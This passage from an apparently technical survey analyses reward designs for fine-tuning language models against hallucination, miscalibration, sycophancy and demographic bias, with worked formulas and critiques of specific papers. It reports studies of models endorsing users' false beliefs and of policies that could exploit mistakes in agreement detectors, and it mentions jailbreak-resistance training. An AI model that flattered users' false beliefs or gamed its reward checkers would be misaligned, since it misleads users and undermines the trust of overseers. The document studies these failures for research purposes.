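The relevance term fixed most of this. Chen and colleagues' main model leaves out the detail term ($\lambda = 0$), so its gains of 23.1 points in precision and 23% in supported claims came from the other two terms. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.01 added about four supported claims and lowered precision by one point, while raising it to 0.1 brought back the padding.

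These numbers come entirely from automatic judges. Chen and colleagues reduced the risk of fitting the policy to one checker by evaluating with the original VeriScore, which uses different models from their fast version, and with a stronger relevance judge than the one used in training. But they did not have people check the results, because they cite an estimate that verifying a long response by hand costs about $4.

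A factual term can also score the reasoning that precedes the answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factuality of the $N$ reasoning steps $z_j$ to a score for the final answer:

$$R = R_{\mathrm{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\mathrm{factuality}}(z_j).$$

Averaging the scores of a completion's individual steps distinguishes between completions that reach the same answer by sound and unsound steps, which comparing their answers with a reference can't do. But like precision, the average doesn't reflect the number of true steps, so a completion of two true steps gets the same reward as one of twenty.

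### Paying for "I don't know"

A reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else gives a policy no reason to admit ignorance. Admitting it costs as much as being wrong, while a guess might be right. Wei and colleagues give abstentions their own value:

$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the answer is correct,} \\ 0 & \text{if the model abstains,} \\ -1 & \text{if the answer is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

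If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, answering earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, and abstaining earns 0. So abstaining pays whenever $p$ is below 50%. More generally, if an abstention is worth $a$, it pays when

$$p < \frac{1+a}{2}.$$

This works even if the model doesn't state or represent $p$, because GRPO estimates it by sampling. In a group with one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, the mean reward is −0.25, so the abstention is above the mean and gets an advantage of +0.30. The correct answer gets +1.51 and each wrong one −0.90. If one of the wrong answers were correct instead, the abstention would fall below the mean and become less likely. In general, an abstention worth 0 gets a positive advantage exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones in its group.

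Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, with retrieved documents in the prompt. Before training, the model answered 48.8% of questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly. The two-valued reward raised correct answers to 60.3% but left 39.5% wrong, so the model almost never abstained. Compared with the two-valued reward, the three-valued reward halved wrong answers to 19.4% and lowered correct answers by about 4 points to 56.6%. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5% of the time.

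They also varied the value of an abstention. The thresholds and the shares of correct answers below follow from their figures by arithmetic.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer if $p$ exceeds | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The policy moves in the direction the thresholds predict. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best value, but their main measure, correct answers minus wrong ones, also scores an abstention as 0, so the reward matches the test. If an abstention were worth half a correct answer to the user, the model in the bottom row would score 51.6 and the model in the middle row 49.2. The right setting depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer in a given application.

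Abstention also makes the policy very sensitive to mistakes by the checker. When Wei and colleagues replaced their model judge with a simple rule-based one, the policy abstained on the vast majority of questions and, judging by its published scores, gave almost no correct answers. The threshold for answering may explain this. If the rule recognises only a fraction $s$ of correct answers, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when $ps$ exceeds 50%. If $s$ is one half, even a policy that was always right would gain nothing by answering.

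More elaborate versions of the reward didn't help. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each question before training, labelled the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was correct, and then gave a reward of +1 for abstaining on it. The difference between correct and wrong answers fell from 37.2 to 32.7 points. They attribute the drop to the labels, which stayed fixed while the limits of the model's knowledge shifted. Adding reward terms for the quality of the reasoning didn't raise that score either, even when they applied only to correct answers.

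### Adding a term for stated confidence

Instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, a model can answer and state how sure it is. Its confidence is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. Damani and colleagues reward correctness and calibration together. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the confidence the model states, the reward is

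$$r = c - (q - c)^2.$$

The squared part is the Brier score, a standard penalty from weather forecasting. Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

Honesty pays best, and this holds for any chance $p$ of being right, because the average reward simplifies to

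$$\mathbb{E}[r] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second part is smallest when $q = p$. This leaves $p^2$, which is largest for the answer most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove both properties. The reward also matches TruthRL's at the extremes of confidence. An answer given with full confidence receives +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, while one given with zero confidence receives 0 either way.

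The correctness term is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being correct would lose 0.24 on average. The logarithmic score also rewards honest forecasts, but its penalty has no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier term while keeping the correctness term, the same honest answer would earn −0.07 on average, and the deliberately wrong answer would again score higher, at 0.

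Damani and colleagues removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from many HotpotQA prompts, so that the model often had reason to be unsure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B once on correctness alone and once with the Brier term added. Accuracy was nearly the same, 63.0% without the Brier term and 62.1% with it. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into bands of stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The error was 0.37 without the Brier term and 0.03 with it.

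The effect was weaker on six unfamiliar datasets, where the calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training on correctness alone, and 0.21 with the Brier term. That's a large improvement, but confidence that is off by 21 points on average is still unreliable. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to one question, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1.

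Wei and colleagues correctly object that a perfectly calibrated model that always answers will still produce falsehoods on questions beyond its knowledge. However, an application can hide answers whose confidence falls below a threshold, and its developer can change that threshold without retraining the model. TruthRL builds the threshold into the policy. The choice between the two approaches depends partly on whether users see the confidence and use it sensibly.

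### Calibration when the reward favours wrong answers

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether rewarding Qwen3-8B for agreeing with falsehoods would damage its calibration. The GRPO reward was +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. A control model instead received supervised training on correct answers to trivia questions. Sahoo then gave all the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured each model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its favoured option.

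The title overstates the results. Calibration error was 0.097 for the untrained model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 after the sycophantic training. Permutation tests comparing the sycophantic model with the untrained model and the control gave p-values of 0.38 and 0.41, so differences of this size could easily be chance, as Sahoo acknowledges. After a standard correction applied once training was finished, the error was 0.042 for the sycophantic model, 0.037 for the control and 0.060 for the untrained model. The sycophantic model's corrected error was therefore lower than the untrained model's, which is hard to reconcile with lasting damage to calibration.

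The experiment may have been too weak to show a larger effect. Qwen3-8B corrected the planted answer in two of the three prompts that Sahoo sampled before training, and the training lasted only 750 steps. A larger effect would also have been hard to interpret, because the training rewarded confident wording as well as agreement. The claim that sycophantic rewards ruin calibration is plausible but unproven.

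### A reward without reference answers

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004 for surveys, asks each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It gives higher scores to answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, from a team at Cornell University, used it as a GRPO reward, with 64 completions to one prompt as the respondents. Each prompt contained a true/false question and a user's opinion about it, and each completion had to give an answer and a percentage.

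Let $\bar{x}_k$ be the share of the group that gave answer $k$, $y_k^i$ the share that completion $i$ predicted, and $\bar{y}_k$ the geometric mean of those predictions. If completion $i$ gave answer $k$, its reward is

$$r_i = \log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_{m} \bar{x}_m \log\frac{y_m^i}{\bar{x}_m}.$$

The first part rewards a surprisingly common answer. The second rewards an accurate prediction and reaches its maximum of zero when the prediction equals the actual shares.

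For example, suppose 48 of the 64 completions accept a user's false claim and 16 reject it. A majority-vote reward would reinforce acceptance. If every completion predicted that 85% would accept the claim, the Truth Serum reward would be −0.16 for accepting it and +0.48 for rejecting it, because rejection was more common than predicted. If every completion instead predicted 60%, the rewards would be +0.17 for accepting and −0.52 for rejecting. The method therefore depends on the predictions, which the second part of the reward is meant to train.

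The Cornell team prove that in large groups, under their assumptions about how the model forms beliefs, an honest answer gets a higher reward on average than one that follows the user. They don't prove that GRPO will therefore make the model honest. "Honest" here means faithful to what the model believes, so the reward can't correct a false belief. The reward also doesn't distinguish a group that always reports its beliefs from one that always reports the opposite, and the team rely on the starting model being closer to the first.

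On SmolLM3-3B, the share of test questions on which the user's opinion changed the model's answer fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%, and accuracy without it fell by 2 points. The same pipeline with a reward for matching the correct answers brought the share of changed answers down to about 5%, so the lack of labels did not hurt performance on this measure. Supervised training on synthetic examples with known answers brought the share down to 1% with about an eightieth of the computation.

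The theory explains only part of this. Training on the surprise part alone made the policy collapse onto a single answer, as the team expected, because nothing then kept the predictions accurate. But training on the prediction part alone cut the share of changed answers by about 14 percentage points, even though that part does not depend on which answer the completion gives. The team suggested two possible explanations but tested neither. They also tried related schemes, and one that uses no predictions but gives a larger reward for agreement on rarer answers worked nearly as well. They conjecture that this larger reward causes the reduction in sycophancy.

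The improvement also didn't carry over reliably to other models. Under the same test prompt, the share of changed answers rose by 0.7 to 3 points on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. It fell by 9 points on Phi-3-mini, but the automatic rule had selected a collapsed version of that model, so the team chose an earlier one by hand, using the correct answers. With 100 test questions and one training run per model, small differences mean little, and the evidence for a large effect comes mainly from SmolLM3-3B.

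## Rewarding invariance to what should not matter

GRPO compares only completions of the same prompt. Suppose a policy always opposes basic income when a student asks and always supports it when a Nobel laureate asks, even though both prompts contain the same passage. The completions within each group all take the same position, so comparing their rewards can't show that the position changes with the asker.

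A developer can fill this gap by scoring each completion against a baseline answer, as the pressure-resistance term $R_p$ does. Alternatively, the training algorithm can sample answers to both prompts in the same step and adjust the rewards according to how the answers differ. The developer can also penalise the unwanted behaviour directly, for example by subtracting points for agreeing with a false claim. A direct penalty needs only one prompt, but it requires a reliable way to recognise the behaviour.

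### Training a model towards its own clean answer

Supervised training can also compare answers with and without pressure. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, used this approach to train GPT-3.5-Turbo to reason the same way whether or not the prompt contained a biasing cue. Training on one kind of cue cut biased reasoning from that cue by 86% on new tasks, and from other kinds of cue by 37% on average. The effect on other cues is useful because developers can't list every cue in advance.

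Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They start from a clean prompt, such as "What is 2+2?" with two options, and make a wrapped version in which the user says they like the wrong option. Before training, the model answers the clean prompt, and this answer $y^*$ becomes the target. One pass of supervised training then minimises

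$$-\log \pi(y^* \mid x_{\mathrm{wrapped}}),$$

which makes the model more likely to write the clean answer when it sees the wrapped prompt.

The target comes from the model itself, so it is never out of date. To test whether this matters, Irpan and colleagues also trained models on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, these models were less accurate and gave in to wrong suggestions more often than models trained on their own fresh answers, except that the smallest model was equally sycophantic either way. Training on fresh answers reduced sycophancy without lowering accuracy.

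They also tried to make the model's internal activations consistent. In a preliminary experiment without training, they ran Gemma 2 2B on a wrapped prompt but replaced its activations with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Activation consistency training teaches the model to produce such activations by itself, by minimising

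$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\| h_{t,l}(x_{\mathrm{wrapped}}) - h^{\mathrm{init}}_{t,l}(x_{\mathrm{clean}}) \big\|^2,$$

where $h_{t,l}$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$, and "init" marks the model before training. After this training, Gemma 2 2B avoided the wrong suggestion 64% of the time, well short of 86%. One reason may be that the training covered only the tokens shared by the ends of both prompts, because training on every position was unstable.

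Across models, matching activations reduced sycophancy about as much as matching outputs, but the two methods changed the model differently. In Gemma 3 4B, training it to match outputs moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, so a model can learn to give more similar answers even as its processing of the prompts diverges.

Both methods assume that the clean answer is good. If it is harmful, the training makes the model consistently harmful, so Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts that the model had handled safely at the start. Factual errors are harder to filter out without reference answers. When the model gets a clean question wrong, training teaches it to repeat that answer under pressure. The baseline answers in the five-term reward have the same weakness, although a reward based on NLI accepts a completion that takes the same position in different words.

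A model may also learn to ignore too much. Irpan and colleagues used the same training against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a refusal. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, output training cut the attack success rate on one benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model then answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked dangerous. After activation training it answered 88.3% of them, but that training stopped far fewer attacks. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding ordinary harmless examples to the training data would fix the drop in answers after output training, but they did not test this.

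### What separate standardisation leaves out

Sometimes a pair of prompts has no obvious clean version to match. For example, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, studied pairs that differ only in a person's race or gender, such as a request for savings advice from a white or a black user. Requiring the two answers to match closely would also penalise harmless differences, such as "his doctor" in one and "her doctor" in the other.

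If completions of one prompt, $x$, earn rewards of 3 and 1, and completions of the other, $x'$, earn 1 and −1, GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, +1 and −1. The average rewards differ by 2, but this difference does not affect the update.

Reward models are trained only on score differences within a prompt, so scores for different prompts have no common scale. Adding 2 to every score under one prompt would raise that prompt's average but leave those differences unchanged. A gap between two prompts' average scores may therefore have nothing to do with the answers.

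A more serious problem is that the reward model may favour different answers under the two prompts. Demir and colleagues checked this by scoring the same answers twice, changing only the person in the prompt. The answers contained no demographic words, so they suited either person equally well. The table shows how much higher the score was when the prompt named a white or male person.

| Comparison | Text written for the white or male prompt | Text written for the black or female prompt |
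|---|---|---|
| Race | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| Gender | +0.379 | +0.088 |

All four numbers are positive, so the reward model gives white and male prompts a general advantage of about 0.24. GRPO removes this advantage because it affects every completion of a prompt equally. The numbers in the left column are larger, which means that text scores relatively better under the prompt that produced it, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. GRPO doesn't remove this bonus, because completions differ in how closely they fit their prompt. Training therefore teaches the policy to tailor its answers to race and gender even where they are irrelevant.

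### Four objectives that connect the two prompts

Demir and colleagues tested four objectives, all of which train on both prompts together. Response matching compares the policy's predictions word by word. For a completion $y$, let $q_t$ and $q'_t$ be the policy's distributions over the next token under $x$ and $x'$, given the same text so far. The training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GRPO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{JS}}(q_t, q'_t)\Big],$$

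where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are equal. This loss also penalises differences in names and pronouns, which is why the other three objectives compare rewards instead of words.

Reward symmetrisation scores each completion under both prompts and averages the results. Before the second scoring, a simple program $\tau$ swaps the demographic words, so that "She can call her doctor tomorrow" becomes "He can call his doctor tomorrow". The new reward is

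$$r^{\mathrm{pair}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,r(x,y) + r(x',\tau(y))\,\big].$$

Averaging scores across the two prompts lowers the reward for a completion that scores well only under its own prompt, but it doesn't penalise the gap between the scores. A completion that scores 10 and 2 averages 6, so it gets a higher reward than one that scores 5 under both prompts.

Reward expectation matching penalises the gap between the average rewards $\mu$ and $\mu'$ of the two prompts, with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2$. Its gradient is

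$$(\mu-\mu')\,\nabla\mu - (\mu-\mu')\,\nabla\mu',$$

so a training step lowers the higher average and raises the lower one. To turn this into a reward for each completion, Demir and colleagues add a correction to the standardised GRPO reward $\hat r_i$:

$$r_i^{\mathrm{exp}} = \hat r_i - \alpha\,(\bar r_{-i} - \bar r')(r_i - \bar r_{-i}).$$

Here $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other completions of $x$, $\bar r'$ is the average reward for $x'$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The first bracket estimates the gap in average reward between the two prompts, leaving out completion $i$ so that it doesn't influence its own weight. The second bracket measures how much better completion $i$ is than the others in its group. The correction for $x'$ has the opposite sign.

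Suppose each prompt has four completions, the average rewards are 4 and 3, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the value used in the experiments. The results are rounded.

| Prompt | Raw reward | Standardised | Correction | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 6 | +1.26 | −0.09 | +1.18 |
| $x$ | 5 | +0.63 | −0.09 | +0.54 |
| $x$ | 3 | −0.63 | +0.18 | −0.45 |
| $x$ | 2 | −1.26 | +0.44 | −0.82 |
| $x'$ | 5 | +1.26 | +0.44 | +1.71 |
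| $x'$ | 4 | +0.63 | +0.18 | +0.81 |
| $x'$ | 2 | −0.63 | −0.09 | −0.72 |
| $x'$ | 1 | −1.26 | −0.09 | −1.35 |

The fourth completion of $x$ scores 2.67 below the average of the other three. That average is 4.67, which is 1.67 above the average for $x'$, so the completion's correction is $-0.1 \times 1.67 \times (-2.67) = +0.44$. Without the correction, the best and worst completions are 2.53 apart under both prompts. With it, they are 2.00 apart under $x$ and 3.06 apart under $x'$, so training improves answers faster on $x'$, where they have been worse. The correction has to come after standardisation, because dividing by the standard deviation would make the two spreads equal again.

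This objective can also close the gap by making the better answers worse. In the example, if the gap were larger than about 6, the correction would outweigh the ordinary reward and training would favour bad completions of $x$. When Demir and colleagues doubled $\alpha$ to 0.2 in the transformed version of the method, general answer quality fell.

The correction in this example may also change the training for no reason. The rewards for $x$ are exactly 1 higher than those for $x'$, which could happen if the policy gives equivalent answers to both prompts and the reward model adds a constant to the rewards for one of them.

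Transformed reward expectation matching avoids this by comparing both sets of answers under the same prompt:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2.$$

If the reward model's scores under $x$ and $x'$ differ only in that those under $x$ are 1 higher, then the answers to $x'$, rewritten by $\tau$ and scored under $x$, average 4, the same as the answers to $x$. Under $x'$, both sets of answers average 3. Both gaps are zero, so the correction is zero too.

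Each completion now has two rewards, its own $r_i$ and the transformed reward $r_i^{\tau} = r(x',\tau(y_i))$, and both contribute to the correction:

$$\hat r_i + \alpha\big[-(\bar r_{-i} - \bar r'^{\,\tau})(r_i - \bar r_{-i}) + (\bar r' - \bar r^{\,\tau}_{-i})(r_i^{\tau} - \bar r^{\,\tau}_{-i})\big].$$

The first product discourages completions that score well under $x$ if the answers to $x$ already score higher under $x$ than the answers to $x'$ do. The second encourages completions that would score well under $x'$ if the answers to $x$ score lower under $x'$ than the answers to $x'$ do.

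Equal average rewards don't guarantee equal answers. If a reward model gave well-written arguments for and against basic income the same score, a policy could argue one side to the student and the other to the laureate without creating a reward gap. Conversely, answers that agree in substance are guaranteed equal rewards only under certain assumptions about the reward model. Comparing positions directly, as the NLI terms do, is therefore still useful for addressing sycophancy.

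### What happened in training

Demir and colleagues built 2,582 prompt pairs (1,636 for race and 946 for gender) from four public datasets. A language model wrote the pairs, and a second model labelled them according to a policy the team had developed with domain experts. A pair is invariant if both prompts call for the same answer, such as cooking instructions (1,737 pairs). It is dependent if the right answer changes, as in a request for notable female or male filmmakers (379 pairs). It is agnostic if the answers could reasonably be the same or different, as with advice before a blind date (466 pairs).

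They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 examples that never mentioned a person. They then ran GRPO on the invariant pairs for 1,000 steps, with 16 completions per prompt. The baseline used only the reward model's score, and each of the other runs added one of the four objectives. Three language models judged the answers for differences in substance, assumed ability and tone, and for unnecessary comments about race or gender.

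Ordinary GRPO made answers more helpful but also more biased. It finished with the lowest judge scores on all four criteria and had the largest difference between demographic groups on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. The four objectives reached about the same general reward as ordinary GRPO with less bias, and transformed reward expectation matching got the highest judge score. However, all four only slowed the growth of bias, so the model still ended up more biased than it had been before RL.

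The failures matched the weaknesses in the formulas. After response matching, the model gave a general job description when asked about the role of a "male change management executive", but described a champion of gender inclusion when asked about a female one. The average divergence per token was only 0.007, but small differences early in an answer can change the rest of it. Reward symmetrisation led the model to write whole paragraphs of unrequested comments on demographics. Demir and colleagues suspect that such comments score well under both prompts, so averaging the scores doesn't discourage them.

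Multiple-choice tests missed much of this. Response matching scored well on them despite its weak open-ended answers. On BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, even the model trained with ordinary GRPO appeared less biased than before RL.

The evidence from the judges also has weaknesses. Each judge saw only one answer and had to imagine how the model would have answered the other prompt, so a judge could miss a difference between two answers that each seem reasonable alone. The judges' agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.26 and 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging over many answers reduces random errors but doesn't remove errors that all three judges share.

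### When demographics do matter

Training only for invariance could teach a model to ignore race and gender even when they are relevant. To test this, Demir and colleagues trained on a mixture of invariant, dependent and demographic-free prompts. They applied reward symmetrisation or the transformed objective only to the invariant pairs and used the ordinary reward for the other prompts.

Based on the judges' scores, this seems to have mostly worked. On dependent prompts, quality fell under ordinary GRPO but stayed close to its starting level with either extra objective. All the trained models made similar use of demographic information where the task required it. On agnostic pairs, models trained with the extra objectives did better on both the judges' criteria for invariant answers and those for dependent answers.

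The benchmark results were less encouraging. Difference Awareness is a multiple-choice test that includes questions where the correct answer treats groups differently. The model trained with the transformed objective answered fewer of those questions correctly than the other trained models did. On DiscrimEval, the difference between groups was as large as under ordinary GRPO. The method seems to preserve appropriate differences in free-form answers, but the multiple-choice result suggests that it may suppress some of them.

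It also requires someone to decide which differences are appropriate. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that their labels involve contestable judgements, and they plan to release the pairs without their evaluation rubrics.

### How optimisation amplifies agreement

A penalty on agreement needs no second prompt, but it needs the right size. Shapira and colleagues derive a size from the way ordinary RLHF amplifies sycophancy. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. With the weights $e^{r/\beta}$ from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the share of endorsing answers changes by

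$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[A] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\big), \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

Endorsement becomes more common exactly when it goes together with high weights among the reference model's own answers. If $p$ is the reference model's share of endorsing answers, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of endorsing and other answers, the change equals

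$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z}.$$

For example, suppose the reference model endorses a false belief 20% of the time, answers that endorse it have a reward of 1, all other answers have a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 1. Then $m_1$ is 2.72 and $m_0$ is 1, and the share of answers that endorse the belief rises from 20% to about 40%. If the reference model almost never endorses the belief, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and this share hardly changes.

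Under light optimisation, meaning a large $\beta$, the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. The direction of the change then depends only on the mean gap,

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[r \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid A=0].$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, endorsement increases, but stronger optimisation can reverse this because it gives more weight to rare high rewards. Suppose endorsing answers always receive a reward of 1, while one correction in ten is excellent and receives 5 and the rest receive 0. Corrections average only 0.5, so light optimisation increases endorsement. With $\beta = 1$, however, corrections have an average weight of 15.7 and endorsing answers have a weight of 2.7, so endorsement falls.

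Shapira and colleagues show that if the reward model can represent the annotators' preferences exactly, $\Delta$ equals the average log-odds that annotators prefer an endorsing answer to a correcting one. $\Delta$ can therefore be negative even when endorsing answers win most comparisons. For example, if 90% of endorsing answers each win with a probability of 70% and the other 10% each win with a probability of 0.01%, endorsing answers win 63% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative.

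Annotators may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but haven't tested, that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

### Deriving the agreement penalty

The penalty comes from a constraint. On a prompt with a false belief, the trained policy must not endorse the belief more often than the reference model does. Among all policies that meet this condition, Shapira and colleagues choose the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. The solution has the same form as before, with an amount $\lambda$ subtracted from the reward of endorsing answers:

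$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r - \lambda A)/\beta}.$$

The penalty multiplies the average weight of endorsing answers by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. Their share returns to $p$ when this reduced weight equals the average weight of the other answers, that is, when $e^{-\lambda/\beta}\,m_1 = m_0$. Solving for $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda = \max\Big\{0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}.$$

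In the example where endorsement rose from 20% to 40%, the right penalty is 1, which brings the share back to 20%. If RLHF would already reduce endorsement, the penalty is zero. Calculating a separate $\lambda$ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with a single value for all prompts that contain a false belief. This keeps endorsement from rising on average, though it could still rise on some prompts.

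The penalty only prevents RLHF from making the policy more sycophantic than the reference model. If the reference model endorses a false belief 60% of the time, the constraint allows the trained policy to do so 60% of the time. A developer who wants to reduce sycophancy below that level needs a larger penalty.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement. They generated 128 answers to each prompt, half under an instruction to support the user and half under an instruction to be accurate, and scored them with three public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the supportive answers scored higher on average. The rate was similar across reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

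They then sampled $N$ new answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As $N$ increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is good evidence that the gap predicts whether sycophancy will rise or fall, since the new answers came from a different model that was not given the two instructions.

The estimate of 30–40% is less certain. The two instructions also produce different styles, and a reward model may favour an encouraging tone rather than agreement, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreement should receive a higher reward. If the estimate includes those prompts, it overstates the problem.

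Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy when a program picked the best of several answers. They also warn that any practical detector of agreement will make mistakes, especially in telling neutrality from mild endorsement, and that training may exploit those mistakes.

### Letting a language model judge the agreement

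A language model can serve as the detector. A Stanford University student tried this in a course project that was not peer reviewed. The student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on two-option science questions in which the user was "pretty sure" of the wrong answer. One reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The other also subtracted a judge model's score, from 0 to 1, for deference to the user.

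On 200 test questions, the correctness reward alone lowered deference by 3.0 points out of 100. The reward with the penalty lowered it by 4.4 points in one run and 7.5 in another, and raised accuracy slightly more. The benefit of the penalty was therefore small and varied between runs.

The student also measured sycophancy inside the model. They took the average difference between the model's activations under instructions to flatter and under instructions to be honest, and used it as a direction for sycophancy. After training with the judge's penalty, the model's answers moved about a tenth of a standard deviation in the sycophantic direction, although the judge rated them less deferential.

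When the untrained model read the trained model's answers, its activations showed almost the same shift, so the text caused the shift, not a hidden change toward sycophancy in the trained model. The judge and the activation measure gave conflicting results for the same answers. When the student added the activation measure to the reward as another penalty, that measure fell by more than a standard deviation, but the judge's score hardly changed. The project tested one model on one task and found small effects, so it is mainly a reason to check a sycophancy penalty with a measure that isn't part of the reward.

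### Agreement with users who are right

Users are often right, so penalising all agreement would also penalise correct answers. The formula from Shapira and colleagues avoids this in principle by applying the penalty only when the user's belief is false. Using it requires knowing which beliefs are false, which is easy when the developer has written the false beliefs into the prompts but much harder with prompts from real users.

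Suppose a developer can't tell the difference and applies the same penalty to all agreement. The harm depends on what else the reward contains. The table shows how often the trained model agrees under two rewards. One gives 2 points for agreement and 1 for truth, while the other gives 1 point for agreement and nothing for truth. Under both, endorsing a false belief earns 1 point more than correcting it. The reference model endorses false beliefs 20% of the time and true ones 80% of the time, and $\beta$ is 1.

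| User's belief | Reward | No penalty | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Either reward | 40% | 20% |
| True | Agreement and truth | 99% | 97% |
| True | Agreement only | 92% | 80% |

If the reward also depends on truth, the penalty removes the extra sycophancy and reduces justified agreement very little. If the reward depends only on agreement, the penalty removes the increase in both sycophantic and justified agreement. Even when the reward depends on truth, a penalty of 4 is too large, because the model would agree with a true belief only 60% of the time, less than before training. The objection is therefore strongest against large penalties and against rewards without a good factual term.

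The choice of training prompts matters as much as the reward formula. In the Stanford project, the user was always wrong and there were only two options, so a model could get every answer right by contradicting the user. The test questions had the same form, so they couldn't reveal this shortcut. Irpan and colleagues also trained and tested with users who suggested wrong answers, but their training was less open to the shortcut because it rewarded the model's own clean answer rather than any disagreement. Neither test measured how the model responds to a user who is right. It would be simple to add prompts with correct suggestions to both training and testing.

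Comparing answers with and without pressure largely avoids penalising justified agreement. If the model already agrees with the user on the clean prompt, it can keep agreeing without penalty. The agreement penalty $R_g$ in the five-term reward applies whatever the baseline answer was, so it can penalise justified agreement.

The comparison causes trouble when the model's clean answer is wrong and the user is right, because a reward for invariance then favours repeating the mistake. If the user only asserts the right answer, keeping the clean answer may still be a sensible policy, since the model can't distinguish this user from a confident user who is wrong. But if the user gives a good reason, the prompt contains new evidence and the model should change its answer.

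## Rewarding sensitivity to the context that should matter

Training a model to resist misleading hints can also make it reject helpful ones. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) wrote each test question in four versions: with no added context, a hint towards a wrong answer, a hint towards the right one, or irrelevant text. They trained Llama-3.2-3B only on questions with misleading hints, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Accuracy with misleading hints rose from 54.4% to 63.3%, but accuracy with correct hints fell from 78.5% to 56.4%.

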